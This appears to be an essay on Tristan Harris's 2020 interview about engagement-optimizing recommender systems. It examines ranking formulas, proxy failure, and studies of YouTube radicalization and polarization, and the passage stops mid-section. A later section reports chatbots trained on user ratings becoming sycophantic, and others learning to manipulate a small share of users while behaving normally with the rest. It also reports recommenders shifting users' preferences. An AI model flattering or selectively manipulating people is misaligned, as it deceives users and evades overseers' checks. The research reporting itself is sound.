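# Tristan Harris's 2020 interview on social media and engagement-optimizing recommender systems

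## The interview and the argument Harris made

Tristan Harris is an American critic of the technology industry and a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns against the harms of consumer technology, from addiction to political extremism. He features prominently in *The Social Dilemma*, a Netflix documentary about social media released in September 2020. He later defended the film's argument on the 80,000 Hours Podcast, a series of long interviews about large global problems, in response to questions from the host, Rob Wiblin. *Tristan Harris on the need to change the incentives of social media* (Wiblin and Harris, 2020) lasts about two and a half hours, and 80,000 Hours published it with a transcript on 3 December 2020.

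The interview was about recommender systems, software that picks and orders items such as posts, videos or groups for each user. Companies commonly judge these systems by engagement, meaning measured activity such as clicks, replies, shares and time spent. Harris argued that companies that depend on engagement end up building systems that harm their users and the societies around them.

Harris studied at Stanford's Persuasive Technology Lab, sold a startup to Google in 2011 and then worked there as a design ethicist. In written testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee in June 2019, he said that he had tried to change Google from within and failed, because companies lack the incentive to change. He also traced his outlook to his childhood hobby of magic, in which a performer needs to know the weak points of the audience's attention but doesn't need to be cleverer than they are.

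*The Social Dilemma*, directed by Jeff Orlowski, cuts between interviews with former technology employees and a drama about a family whose teenage son drifts into an extremist movement. By Harris's count, 38 million households watched it in its first 28 days on Netflix. In *What ‘The Social Dilemma’ Gets Wrong* (2020), a seven-point rebuttal that Bloomberg (2020) covered in early October, Facebook accused the film of sensationalism and of leaving out everyone who disagreed with it. Wiblin, more mildly, also thought the producers had given too little room to the other side. He was sympathetic to the film's conclusions but not convinced by its arguments.

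### From advertising to "human downgrading"

Harris's argument starts with how Facebook and YouTube make money. Most people use them for free, and the companies sell advertisers the chance to reach those users, so more attention gives them more to sell. Because people have only so many waking hours, services compete for the same time, and a company that declines to use an effective trick for holding attention risks losing its users' time to one that does. Harris calls this competition a "race to the bottom of the brain stem."

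In his Senate testimony, Harris described the race in stages. Designers began with the screen. Pulling down to refresh a feed works like pulling the lever of a slot machine, and infinite scroll removes the natural stopping point at the bottom of a page. They then added follower counts and likes, which hook people on attention from one another, and photo filters, which tie that approval to an altered face. After that, companies competed to build the algorithm that could best predict what would keep a given person watching.

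Harris uses most of his imagery to explain the prediction step. He asks listeners to picture a voodoo doll of each user inside the company's computers. Every click or view makes the doll a little more like the person, and the system tests videos on the doll to predict which would keep the person watching longest. He adds that a company can predict people better by improving its models or by making people simpler and more reactive, and he thinks technology does both.

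Harris calls the combined effects "human downgrading." They include shorter attention spans, isolation, addiction, polarization and the loss of a shared sense of what is true, and he argues that they reinforce one another. Shorter attention spans favor short messages, and short messages about hard problems enrage people who disagree with them. Angry, isolated people are then more susceptible to conspiracy theories. Asked which harm was worst, Harris put the loss of a shared reality at or near the top, because a society that cannot agree on facts cannot act on climate change or any other large danger. He compares the pattern to climate change, where scientists studying reefs, glaciers and insects turned out to be studying effects of the same cause.

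Nobody disputes that advertising pays for these services, but Facebook does dispute what Harris infers from it. The company wrote that its News Feed teams have no incentive to increase time spent, and it cited a 2018 ranking change that cut use by 50 million hours a day. Spread over the 2.3 billion users whom Harris counted in 2019, that is a little under 80 seconds per person per day, a real but small sacrifice. Harris granted in the interview that Facebook had made changes that lowered both engagement and revenue. His argument therefore has to be that these companies put revenue first on average and over years, not that they maximize time spent in every decision. That claim is more believable but much harder to check.

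### What people want and what they watch

Wiblin said that having studied economics makes him slow to accept that a product is bad for people who keep choosing it. Economists usually infer people's preferences from their choices. Harris responded with the example of a car crash on Highway 101 in San Francisco. Every driver who passes turns to look, so a company that took looking as evidence of wanting would conclude that the whole world wants car crashes. Harris said that attention is not a choice, and that technology that doesn't distinguish what people want from what they will watch will do long-term harm.

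This seems right as far as it goes, and how a ranking formula comes to treat what people look at as what they want is a technical question. But Harris also made a stronger claim, that if someone can manipulate people's feelings enough, what follows isn't really a choice. He never said how much manipulation is enough, and novels and friends also influence people's feelings. The car crash example doesn't depend on the stronger claim, only on drivers wanting fewer crashes, if asked on a calm day, than their glances suggest.

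Harris's target is a business that needs its product to get better every year at steering behavior, above all at keeping people on the site. Someone can open Facebook to look up one thing and still be there an hour later without any ad having persuaded them of anything. Listeners often take Harris to be saying that online ads are dangerously persuasive. Wiblin pressed him on this, saying he felt little influence from the ads he saw. Harris replied that everyone thinks so, and then agreed that advertising is "not that persuasive overall." A study finding that ads barely change purchases or votes would therefore not refute his main argument.

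Harris did not always keep to this argument. Minutes later he described political campaigns that send frightening messages to neurotic voters, which is a claim about the power of advertisements and needs separate evidence. When Wiblin pointed out that people also tailor their arguments in private conversation, Harris said that a campaign can tell two voters opposite things without anyone noticing. That is a fair worry, though it concerns accountability more than persuasion.

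### Wiblin's three kinds of harm

Wiblin grouped the film's complaints into three categories and looked in each for a market failure, meaning a reason why people's free choices might leave them worse off.

The failure is easy to see in political beliefs. People follow politics partly for entertainment, or to feel good about their own side, and believing something false does a voter almost no harm. Suppose, for illustration, that one vote has a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding an election, and that the wrong winner would cost each citizen $10,000. A badly informed vote then has an expected cost of a tenth of a cent to the voter, but $300,000 across a country of 300 million people. The voter has almost no selfish reason to give up an enjoyable falsehood, and a feed that supplies one serves that voter well. Harris described similar spillovers outside politics. He said that when more people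 spend their evenings scrolling alone, everyone else has fewer people to meet.

Wiblin found compulsive use harder to explain, because the person harmed is the one who keeps opening the app. He traced the failure to how the company makes money. Users want the benefits of a service and don't particularly want to spend hours on it, but the company earns from those hours, so it makes the product as "grabby" as it can. Wiblin later offered a counterargument. People take stock at New Year, decide that Facebook isn't improving their lives, and leave, so a far-sighted company might earn more from a product that nobody regrets using. Harris said that Facebook had already reasoned this way when it adopted his slogan, "time well spent." He had given a better reply earlier in the conversation, when he said that a teenager who deletes Instagram after seeing the film loses touch with classmates who still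 arrange their homework and social lives there. If each of them stays because the others stay, continued use is poor evidence that any of them benefits.

Wiblin's last category was outside influence, in which companies and advertisers predict people too well and shift their beliefs too easily, until people do things their wiser selves wouldn't endorse. He found this hard to pin down and named no clear market failure behind it. Harris's remarks about doctors and lawyers suggest one, which economists call asymmetric information. A client cannot judge the advice of someone who knows far more, and Harris thinks a platform knows more about its users than any doctor or lawyer does. Asymmetric information explains how a platform could exploit users without their noticing, but not how often that happens.

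### Old fears, tabloids and Australia

Wiblin then asked how anyone could tell a justified fear about a new medium from a moral panic. Earlier generations had worried that bicycles would corrupt morals and that Pac-Man would make children violent.

Harris said that some of the old fears were accurate. Television did isolate people, he said, citing the political scientist Robert Putnam's *Bowling Alone*. He also pointed to scale, since one set of design choices influenced three billion people, and said that most technology executives he knew kept their own children off social media. None of this amounts to a test. Scale makes a harm more serious without making it more likely, and the habits of Harris's acquaintances are weak evidence. The television example even weakens his case, since he allowed that society had adapted to some earlier media. Harris did mention in passing one concrete difference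 that answers Wiblin: Facebook, unlike Pac-Man, was actively recommending groups that people had not looked for.

Wiblin also suspected that critics were comparing social media with a world in which people form their views by reading Wikipedia and thinking hard, when the real alternative includes tabloids, cliffhangers before commercial breaks, and friends who all vote the same way. Harris responded that text makes credibility easy to fake, because anyone can invent a plausible local newspaper, and that a Facebook made of live video calls would spread fewer conspiracy theories. This didn't give Wiblin the comparison with tabloids he had asked for, since tabloids are text too and a video-call Facebook is another imaginary alternative. Harris's argument about personalization was better. Tabloid readers know roughly what the paper's other readers saw that day, but users of a personalized feed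 don't know what others saw and tend to assume it was the same.

Wiblin suggested that the internet alone might explain the growth of fringe beliefs. Without Facebook, he said, people who think the moon is made of peanut butter would find each other on a forum, and his own movement, effective altruism, could hardly have formed before the internet. Harris replied that a lone believer with a website has to attract visitors one at a time, whereas Facebook made it very easy to start a group and then recruited members through automatic recommendations and invitations. His example was a new mother in a group about homemade baby food whom Facebook steered toward anti-vaccine groups. Old websites lacked this mechanism, and researchers can look for its effects.

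Wiblin challenged Harris's argument by offering WhatsApp as a rough control group. The messaging service has no ranked feed, yet conspiracy theories spread there too, sometimes leading to murder. Harris attributed this to low digital literacy and people's tendency to believe what others around them believe. His explanation is plausible, but it implies that some of the worst harms can occur without a recommender system or an advertising model.

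Wiblin's last general doubt was that Australia, where he grew up, had the same platforms as the United States but did not seem much angrier than it had been ten or fifteen years before. Harris said that social media amplifies whatever division it finds, so a country that starts out polarized reaches open hatred sooner than one that starts calmer or has more than two parties. He added that foreign governments had singled out the United States. This answers the objection and implies that calmer countries should follow the same path later. But without a rate of amplification, the theory fits almost any pattern, because a country that stays calm may just be early in the process.

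### A film about 2018

Near the end, Harris defended the film against the charge of exaggeration. He said most of his material dated from the beginning of 2018, when few people were discussing these problems and the platforms had not yet dealt with them. The platforms did act after that. In January 2019, YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer videos such as those claiming that the Earth is flat, a change affecting less than one percent of its content. That December, YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* reported that the company had made more than 30 changes and that Americans were spending an average of 70% less time watching "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules, through recommendations from channels they did not subscribe to. By October 2020, YouTube was reporting that the views prominent channels about QAnon, a conspiracy theory about a secret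 ring of child abusers, got from such recommendations had dropped by over 80%.

The dates show that Harris did not invent a problem, but they do less to defend the filmmakers, who first screened *The Social Dilemma* in January 2020, a month after YouTube published its 70% figure. Facebook complained that the film does not acknowledge efforts of this kind at all. Harris used the changes as evidence for his argument, asking why YouTube would have cut recommendations of conspiracy theories if they were not a problem. The cuts show that YouTube had been making such recommendations, but they do not show how many people's minds those recommendations had changed. A company may also change its product to avoid bad press.

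Outsiders could not verify the improvement either. Thompson (2020) noted in *YouTube's Plot to Silence Conspiracy Theories* that YouTube would not release the internal data behind its figures. Harris compared this to Exxon owning every station that measures carbon dioxide.

Harris concluded that people should "zoom out" and judge the broad trend, because the algorithms change from week to week and any particular finding soon goes out of date. That is reasonable advice for a campaigner, but it makes his claim hard to test. Either result of a study can fit the claim, since a finding of little harm may mean that the platform had just fixed the problem under pressure from critics, and a finding of great harm can be put down to the incentives. Harris fell back on saying that the system pushes people toward extremes when "left unchecked," but by late 2020 nobody was leaving it unchecked. Climate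 scientists can defend a broad trend because they have long, independent records of temperature and ice. A comparable claim about social media would have to specify a platform, a period and a measured outcome, and Harris mostly declined to commit to a claim that specific. When Wiblin asked what he most worried about being wrong about, Harris spoke of self-delusion in general and said he had no specific claim in mind.

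In a short afterword, Wiblin left listeners to decide whether conspiracy theories have more influence than they used to and, if so, whether recommendations are the reason.

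## How engagement ranking works, and whether it is misaligned optimization

How an app builds its feed when someone opens it partly determines whether its recommendations could spread conspiracy theories in the way Harris feared.

The software first gathers candidates: recent posts from accounts the user follows, plus posts from strangers that resemble things the user has responded to before. A model trained on past behavior then estimates how likely this user is to take each of several actions on each candidate, such as liking it, replying to it or hiding it. The software turns those estimates into one number,

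score = sum of (weight × predicted probability of action),

and puts the highest-scoring posts first. It records what the user does with them, and the company retrains the model on those records. Each round of predictions therefore depends partly on what earlier rounds put on the screen.

The company chooses the weights, and they strongly affect the ranking. In an invented example, a like has a weight of 1 and a reply has a weight of 10. Post A explains how to fix a bicycle. The model predicts a 10% chance that the user will like it and a 2% chance that they will reply, so it scores 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.30. Post B insults cyclists. The model predicts a 5% chance of each, so it scores 0.05 + 0.50 = 0.55. Post B ranks higher, although the user is half as likely to like it.

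Now suppose the company also surveys users about which posts were worth their time, and they rate A 0.7 and B 0.2. If the company adds λ times the rating to each post's score, A scores 0.30 + 0.7λ and B scores 0.55 + 0.2λ, so A comes first once λ exceeds 0.5. Raising λ leaves the predictions unchanged but increases how many replies the company will give up for a post that people value.

### The weights X published

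Outsiders can check this description against the working code of X, formerly Twitter. According to Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, X added the actual weights to its public repository on 13 August 2026. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted walkthrough of that release, describes a system that gathers a few thousand candidate posts, makes about sixty predictions for each and shows the user 35 of them. Its formula is the weighted sum above. A like had a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying the link 20, and reporting the post −234.

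Each weight multiplies the predicted probability that a particular viewer will take an action, such as liking or reporting a post, not the number of other people who did. Some readers divided 234 by 0.5 and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are so rare that they need a huge weight to affect the ranking at all. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a report lowers the score by 0.234, about as much as a 47% chance of a like raises it.

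X then adjusts the total. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, and posts from strangers keep 75%. X also changes the weights. Mick compared successive releases in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* and found that by December 2026 the weight for a like had risen to 0.708, while the penalty for a predicted "not interested" had grown from 43.2 in August to 55.72. Such changes are normal. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* noted that Twitter had already revised its 2023 weights once since publishing them. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system* page lists predictions and inputs instead of working code. The predictions include the likelihood that a user will skip a story, and the inputs include the seconds that user spent on status updates in the past 14 days.

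Harris was right that these systems rely on predictions of behavior. But "maximizing engagement" only loosely describes a formula that includes large penalties, and a company can change what the formula rewards without changing its business model.

### When Facebook replaced its proxy

Facebook made a change of that kind in 2018. Harris told Wiblin, while admitting he didn't know all the details, that the company had moved from maximizing engagement to maximizing what it called "meaningful social interactions." Roughly, a post would rank higher if the system predicted that friends would interact with one another over it.

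Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz reported Facebook's scoring weights in the Wall Street Journal in 2021, based on internal documents. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a plain reshare earned five, and a substantial comment earned thirty, whether it congratulated a relative or insulted a stranger. Wiblin and Harris discussed one result. Several European political parties had asked Facebook whether it had changed the feed, because their policy documents were getting fewer views and their most polarizing posts were getting more. Hagey and Horwitz reported similar complaints, along with warnings from Facebook's researchers about unhealthy effects on politics and news.

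A proxy is a measurable quantity used in place of the real goal. Facebook had replaced a bad proxy, time spent, with one that sounded much better. The new proxy also failed, because comments stop being good evidence of friendship once publishers learn that comments bring them readers. Economists call this Goodhart's law.

Facebook's goal is not entirely clear, though. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, presented the change as a way to improve people's well-being, but the documents also showed that the company was worried about users commenting and posting less. If Facebook mainly wanted more comments, the new formula optimized for what it wanted.

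### Do people value what they engage with?

Harris's car crash example predicts that a feed built from engagement will differ from the feed people would ask for. Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested this on Twitter in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025). In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that the ranking algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants judged all the tweets in random order, without being told which set each came from.

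The ranked tweets expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility toward the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. They also left readers feeling worse about those opponents, by 0.17. When asked whether they wanted to see tweets like these, readers slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, by 0.06, but for political tweets they preferred the chronological feed, by 0.18.

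Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by what the person said they wanted. Anger and hostility fell, but nearly all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, and attacks on the other side stayed at about the same level. The pool was small, and the engagement-ranking algorithm had selected half of it, so a platform with millions of posts to choose from might do better. A feed that follows each user's stated wishes could still be bad for everyone else.

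A newer study found a similar gap on X. For *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) surveyed 715 users about their personal values and compared the answers with their feeds. Posts that clashed with a user's values were more likely to reach the algorithmic feed than posts that matched them, according to Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026). Replies seem to be one reason, since they made up only 6.8% of interactions but appeared to carry disproportionate weight, according to Slashdot's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*. Some of the gap might appear in any feed that adds strangers' posts, since people choose whom to follow but not whose posts are recommended.

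These findings support Harris on the main point and contradict him on a smaller one. He told Wiblin that every flick of the finger brings up something that agrees with the user. X's algorithm seems to do roughly the opposite, showing people more of what they object to. The data fit much better with his other description, of a feed that keeps supplying evidence that the other side is abominable.

The best evidence on the time people spend comes from an experiment by three economists with about 2,000 American smartphone users, reported in *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022). Participants who could set limits on their own future use cut it by about 16% without being paid to. Others were paid to cut back for three weeks and kept using their phones less after the payments stopped, as one would expect if phone use is habitual. *Digital Addiction* combines these results with an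 economic model to estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use.

That is a lot of unwanted scrolling, so "people keep choosing it" is a weak defense. But self-control problems don't explain the other two-thirds or so of use. The experiment also didn't vary the ranking, so it can't show how much of the habit comes from the algorithm and how much comes from having many friends reachable by phone.

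### What the DeepMind paper proves

Harris also claimed that recommendations reinforce themselves. He cited a paper from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and said the researchers admit in it that YouTube has a self-reinforcing effect that gives people more and more of an echo chamber. The paper, *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019), does not contain that statement.

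The mathematical model represents a user's interest in an item as a number μ, positive for liking and negative for dislike, and sets the chance of a click at 1/(1 + e^(−μ)). In the simulations, interest rises by a small step δ after a click and falls by δ when the user sees the item and ignores it. With δ = 0.01, a user at μ = 0 clicks half the time, and interest doesn't change on average. At μ = 1 the user clicks 73% of the time, so each showing adds 0.0046 on average, and this gain grows as interest rises. Below zero, interest falls on average in the same way, so small initial likes and dislikes both tend to grow stronger.

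Jiang and colleagues call interest "weakly degenerate" if its distance from the starting point has no upper bound over time, and "strongly degenerate" if that distance eventually passes any given bound and stays above it. They prove that, given a technical continuity condition, interest is weakly degenerate if it always has a chance of rising when above some threshold and of falling when below it. A number that moves up or down by coin flip meets that condition, so weak degeneracy alone is no cause for alarm. Strong degeneracy also requires that steps be limited in size and that interest, once extreme, move further outward on average.

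They then simulated five recommenders, each showing five items at a time over 5,000 steps. Recommenders that knew the user perfectly narrowed the user's interests fastest. Two standard learning algorithms, which use some recommendations to explore, were slower. Random choice was slowest, but even it led to extremes eventually, because the runaway process is built into the assumptions about the user and the recommender only affects its speed. They propose adding new items quickly enough that no item has to be shown an unlimited number of times.

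All of these results come from synthetic data. The paper shows that *if* people's interests respond to exposure in this way, accurate recommenders make the problem worse, but it has no evidence that YouTube's users respond like this. Harris may have been remembering the press coverage, since the headline of MIT Technology Review's *DeepMind is asking how Google helped turn the internet into an echo chamber* takes it for granted that Google did so. *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, a paper hosted by Facebook's research division, raises the possibility that users come to seek out objectionable videos, but its analysis is also theoretical.

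Evidence from real users is less clear. Nguyen and colleagues (2014), in *Exploring the Filter Bubble*, found that recommendations on the film site MovieLens narrowed slightly over time, but that the narrowing was smaller among users who took the recommendations than among those who ignored them. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*, described the evidence for such effects as mixed and complained that almost every paper defines them differently.

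### Making people easier to predict

Harris claimed that the machines profit by making people more predictable. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had given a more precise version in *Human Compatible* (2019). Suppose an algorithm learns by trial and error to maximize clicks over a long period. It can find posts that suit the user, or show posts that gradually make the user easier to suit. Nobody has to program the second strategy, because a reward based only on clicks does not favor the first. Russell added that people with extreme political views click more predictably.

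This argument is incomplete because predictability alone isn't worth anything. A user who reliably clicks on nothing is perfectly predictable and earns the company nothing. Changing a user benefits the algorithm only if the user then clicks more. Someone who clicks on 90% of posts about one party's crimes is worth more to the company than someone who clicks on half of all posts about politics and half of all posts about gardening. Whether extremists click like the first person is an empirical question, on which Russell offered an intuition but no data.

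In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan, Russell and Hadfield-Menell (2022) studied how recommenders can shift users' preferences to make them easier to satisfy. They simulated users whose tastes changed with what they saw, and trained a model on past interactions to predict how a new recommender would change those tastes. Recommenders that optimized over a long horizon shifted the simulated users' preferences. When the researchers penalized shifts beyond those they had defined as safe, such as the changes that would happen without interference, the recommender avoided the manipulative behavior and still generated engagement.

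So a recommender does have an incentive to change its users' tastes, at least if it optimizes over long periods and those tastes can be changed. There is little evidence that deployed systems do this. To find out, researchers would need to assign people to different recommenders for months and measure their tastes without relying on clicks, and only the companies can easily do that. Harris presented such changes as already happening, but it would have been fairer to call them a plausible risk.

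### A technical fault or an economic one?

Harris speaks mainly of incentives, but some people who work on AI safety see recommenders as an early case of misaligned optimization, in which a system successfully pursues an objective that differs from what the people it affects want. In their Effective Altruism Forum essay *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* (2019), Ivan Vendrov and Jeremy Nixon argued that fixing recommenders would be valuable in itself and would help with aligning more general AI. In both cases, engineers have to infer what people want from poor evidence, and companies have to be willing to act on the answer.

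One can object that the algorithm does what its owner wants. If Facebook wants revenue and the feed produces it, then the fault is economic rather than technical, and better engineering would only get Facebook more revenue.

Engagement ranking can involve two different gaps, one between the metric and what the company wants, and another between what the company wants and what its users want. X's treatment of reply-bait shows the first. X had rewarded replies, people had learned to fish for them, and X didn't like the result. Mick found that X had begun labeling posts that fish for replies and that, by X's own description, a labeled post gets no credit for predicted replies. One switch is missing from the public code, however, so outsiders can't confirm that the rule is live. Facebook's 2018 change shows both gaps. Its researchers thought the formula was doing damage, but Hagey and Horwitz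 reported that Zuckerberg resisted some of their fixes when these threatened to reduce interactions. Better methods can close the first gap, but they can't make a company accept less revenue, and most of Harris's complaints concern the second gap.

A more technical objection is that many rankers don't plan. X's formula scores each post by what the user will probably do with it now, so it can't be following a plan to change anyone. This counts against the more sinister readings of Harris. But some deployed systems look further ahead. Chen and colleagues (2019) described a YouTube recommender that used reinforcement learning, in which a recommendation gets some credit for what the user does later. A company can also select for long-run effects without any algorithm that plans. If it tests many versions of a short-sighted ranker and keeps those that bring users back, a habit-forming version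 will tend to be kept. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) demonstrated something close to this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, where an outer selection process led short-sighted learners to change the conditions they would face later.

Wiblin's economic objection is that people choose to stay. Bursztyn and colleagues (2023) tested this on American college students in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*. On average, students wanted $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks while their classmates kept it, but would have paid $28 for everyone, themselves included, to be off it. For Instagram the figures were $47 and $10. The students understood their own interests, and many would have preferred that nobody used the apps, which supports Harris's point about the teenager who deletes Instagram alone. The experiment doesn't show that ranking causes the trap, though,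 since a chronological TikTok might have the same effect.

The view that engagement ranking is misaligned optimization seems right but limited. Recommenders optimize proxies that diverge from what people value, and the Twitter results on politics are a measured example. But most of the remedy lies outside engineering, so recommenders are less useful as practice for aligning general AI than Vendrov and Nixon hoped, unless the makers of general AI turn out to have the same incentives as the platforms.

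### Chatbots and the thumbs-up

In *The AI Dilemma*, a March 2023 talk, Harris and Aza Raskin, a fellow co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, called social media humanity's first contact with AI and warned that chatbots would bring a race for intimacy. By 2025 Harris was describing a race for attachment, in which companies compete to become the thing a lonely person talks to.

Chatbot training is technically close to engagement ranking. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, using ratings as a proxy for a good answer much as ranking systems use replies as a proxy for a good post. In April 2025 OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that flattered users and endorsed bad ideas, and began withdrawing it within days. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down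 ratings, which had probably weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. The update had done well in tests with users.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots on feedback from simulated users, only some of whom would reward manipulation. Even when those users were just 2% of the total, the chatbot learned to recognize and manipulate them while behaving normally with everyone else. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that real people do reward flattery. People who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering chatbot rated its answers as better, and they became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up.

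This is a problem for two of the simplest remedies for social media, which are asking people what they value and ending the sale of their attention to advertisers. A thumbs-up is a stated preference, much like the survey rating in the bicycle example, so asking people what they value doesn't remove the problem when they value being agreed with. A company can also build a product that tells people what they want to hear without selling their attention, the practice Harris blames. ChatGPT carried no advertising in April 2025 and earned its money largely from subscriptions.

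## What studies show about extremism, polarization and teenagers

Harris argued that social media had turned people into extremists, made teenagers ill and set Americans against one another. A feed can depart from what people value without having these effects. His claims about extremism are the easiest to check because they came with specific figures.

### Where the 64% came from

Harris told Wiblin that, by Facebook's own research, its recommendations accounted for 64% of the extremist groups people joined. He later dated the research to 2018. He seems to have combined two internal presentations that Horwitz and Seetharaman (2020) described in *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive*. The 64% comes from a 2016 presentation by Monica Lee, a sociologist at Facebook, who had found extremist content thriving in more than a third of the large German political groups.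 The 2018 presentation warned about what the algorithms would do "if left unchecked," a phrase Harris also used.

Lee's figure is a share of joins, not of groups. Most of those joins came through two features, "Groups You Should Join" and "Discover." The evidence is good because Facebook could see how each member arrived, and because other employees told the reporters that the problem was not unique to Germany. But we don't have the same percentage for ordinary groups. If recommendations also produced 64% of joins to gardening groups, the figure would describe how people found groups on Facebook in 2016 and would not show that recommendations favored extremism. The figure also doesn't show what the new members believed before they joined. It still supports Harris's reply to Wiblin about the peanut-butter moon, that Facebook was recruiting for such groups.

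### Fifteen billion out of how many?

Harris also said that YouTube had recommended videos from Infowars, Alex Jones's conspiracy outlet, 15 billion times, more than the combined traffic of Fox News, the Guardian, the BBC and the New York Times. He described this as a rough minimum count by him and his colleagues. Wiblin asked how many recommendations YouTube makes in total. Harris gave no number but replied that even a tiny share of a billion hours watched daily is huge.

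By a rough estimate, Infowars' 15 billion recommendations would be about one in 3,000 of those YouTube made in a year. If each viewing lasts ten minutes, a billion hours a day is six billion viewings. At 20 recommendations per viewing, a typical number beside a desktop video in 2020, YouTube would make 120 billion recommendations a day, so 15 billion would take three hours. The ten minutes is a guess, but even a tenfold error would leave the share well below 1%. That may still be far too much promotion for a man who claimed that a school shooting was staged. The comparison with news sites is wrong, though, because their traffic counts people who clicked, while a recommendation is only a link on a screen.

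Harris's third figure was a cut of "something like 70% to 80%" in YouTube's recommendations of conspiracy theories and borderline content. The range comes from two company posts in which YouTube reported drops in viewing, not in the number of recommendations. The 2019 post gave a 70% drop in watch time, and the 2020 post gave an 80% drop in views of QAnon channels. An outside study, *A Longitudinal Analysis of YouTube's Promotion of Conspiracy Videos* (2020), found an overall decline in recommendations of conspiracy videos, but warned that people with a history of watching them could still end up in a filter bubble.

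### The dispute over anonymous viewing

In June 2019, Willison (2019) posted a quotation in which Harris imagined being YouTube and wanting people to watch more: "I'm always going to steer you toward Crazytown." That December, Ledwich and Zaitsev (2019) reported nearly the opposite in *Algorithmic Extremism*. They categorized 816 political channels and recorded what YouTube recommended alongside their videos. The recommendations directed viewers away from conspiracy and white-identity channels and toward mainstream outlets, including Fox News. They tested four claims about radicalization and found partial support for one, that radical videos lead to more of the same.

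Wiblin had raised this paper before the recording began. Harris rightly objected that it covered only anonymous viewing, and that someone with a history of going down rabbit holes might see something else. Ledwich and Zaitsev named anonymity as their main limitation, and said they had noticed recommendations becoming more specific with each video watched. In *A critique of “Algorithmic Extremism”*, McCann rewrote their abstract to cover only new users without a viewing history, which fairly describes what they had measured. Ledwich and Zaitsev also measured YouTube after its 2019 changes, so they could not refute a claim about 2018.

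Research on the other side also had weaknesses. *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (2019) tracked where people left comments over time. Ledwich and Zaitsev replied that hardly anyone comments, citing the psychologist Jordan Peterson's most popular video, which had 4.7 million views and about ten thousand comments.

Later researchers gave artificial accounts a viewing history, and some of their results supported Harris's view. *Recommender systems and the amplification of extremist content* compared YouTube, Reddit and Gab, and found that YouTube promoted extreme material. *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer* (2022) found ideological bias on the homepage and in the "up next" list. Because the researchers chose what the accounts watched, these experiments show what YouTube would offer a devoted partisan, but not how many such people exist or what they would have found without recommendations.

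### Following real viewers

For *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users* (2022), Chen, Nyhan and colleagues recruited 1,181 Americans who let a browser extension log the YouTube videos they watched and the recommendations beside them from July to December 2020. Only 6% watched anything from a channel that experts had labeled extremist, and 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on such channels. People who already subscribed to at least one extremist channel accounted for 85% of the views of these channels. About half of all views followed a visit to another site.

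Chen and colleagues also defined a "rabbit hole" strictly, as following a recommendation to a more extreme type of channel while subscribing to no channel of that type. This happened to 3% of participants and made up 0.01% of video visits. Three percent of YouTube's roughly 250 million American users would be 7.5 million people in about five months, although watching one such video is far from adopting extreme views.

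This largely answers Harris's objection, since the recommendations were personalized, but it doesn't establish how people came to subscribe. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that YouTube may have radicalized susceptible people before 2019, in which case its earlier recommendations would have led to their subscriptions.

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, asked what people would have watched if they had only followed recommendations. They took the viewing histories of 125 real users, deliberately including many heavy consumers of far-right videos, and had four logged-in bots watch the same 60 videos from each history. One bot then watched the next 60 videos the person had chosen. The second took the top recommendation each time, the third a random one from the sidebar and the fourth a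 random one from the homepage. On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the person did, and the gap was widest for the most partisan people. When a far-right viewer switched to moderate videos, far-right recommendations nearly disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos, though they lingered on the homepage.

That rules out Crazytown as a description of YouTube in the early 2020s, but it doesn't rule out a slower effect. Hosseinmardi and colleagues treat a person's choices as their preferences, so a recommender that had changed someone's taste over years could still look moderate compared with those choices. *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (2020) found that people's political viewing on YouTube reflected preferences they showed across the web, which makes gradual influence by the recommender less likely to be the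 main explanation.

Ranking might also influence the people who make videos. *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (2026) treats extremism as a product of both what viewers want and what platforms encourage creators to make. Studies using browser logs or bots could not detect that influence, because they take the existing videos as given.

### Why feed experiments disagree about polarization

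Harris said Americans were watching two different movies of reality, each full of evidence that the other side deserved no sympathy. He also cited a study in which each negative moral-emotional word added to a tweet raised retweets by about 17%. Brady and colleagues reported a similar figure, about 20%, in *Emotion Shapes the Diffusion of Moralized Content in Social Networks* (2017). But a post can spread without changing how its readers feel. Researchers often measure affective polarization, meaning dislike of people who support the other side, by asking people to rate the opposing party from 0 to 100.

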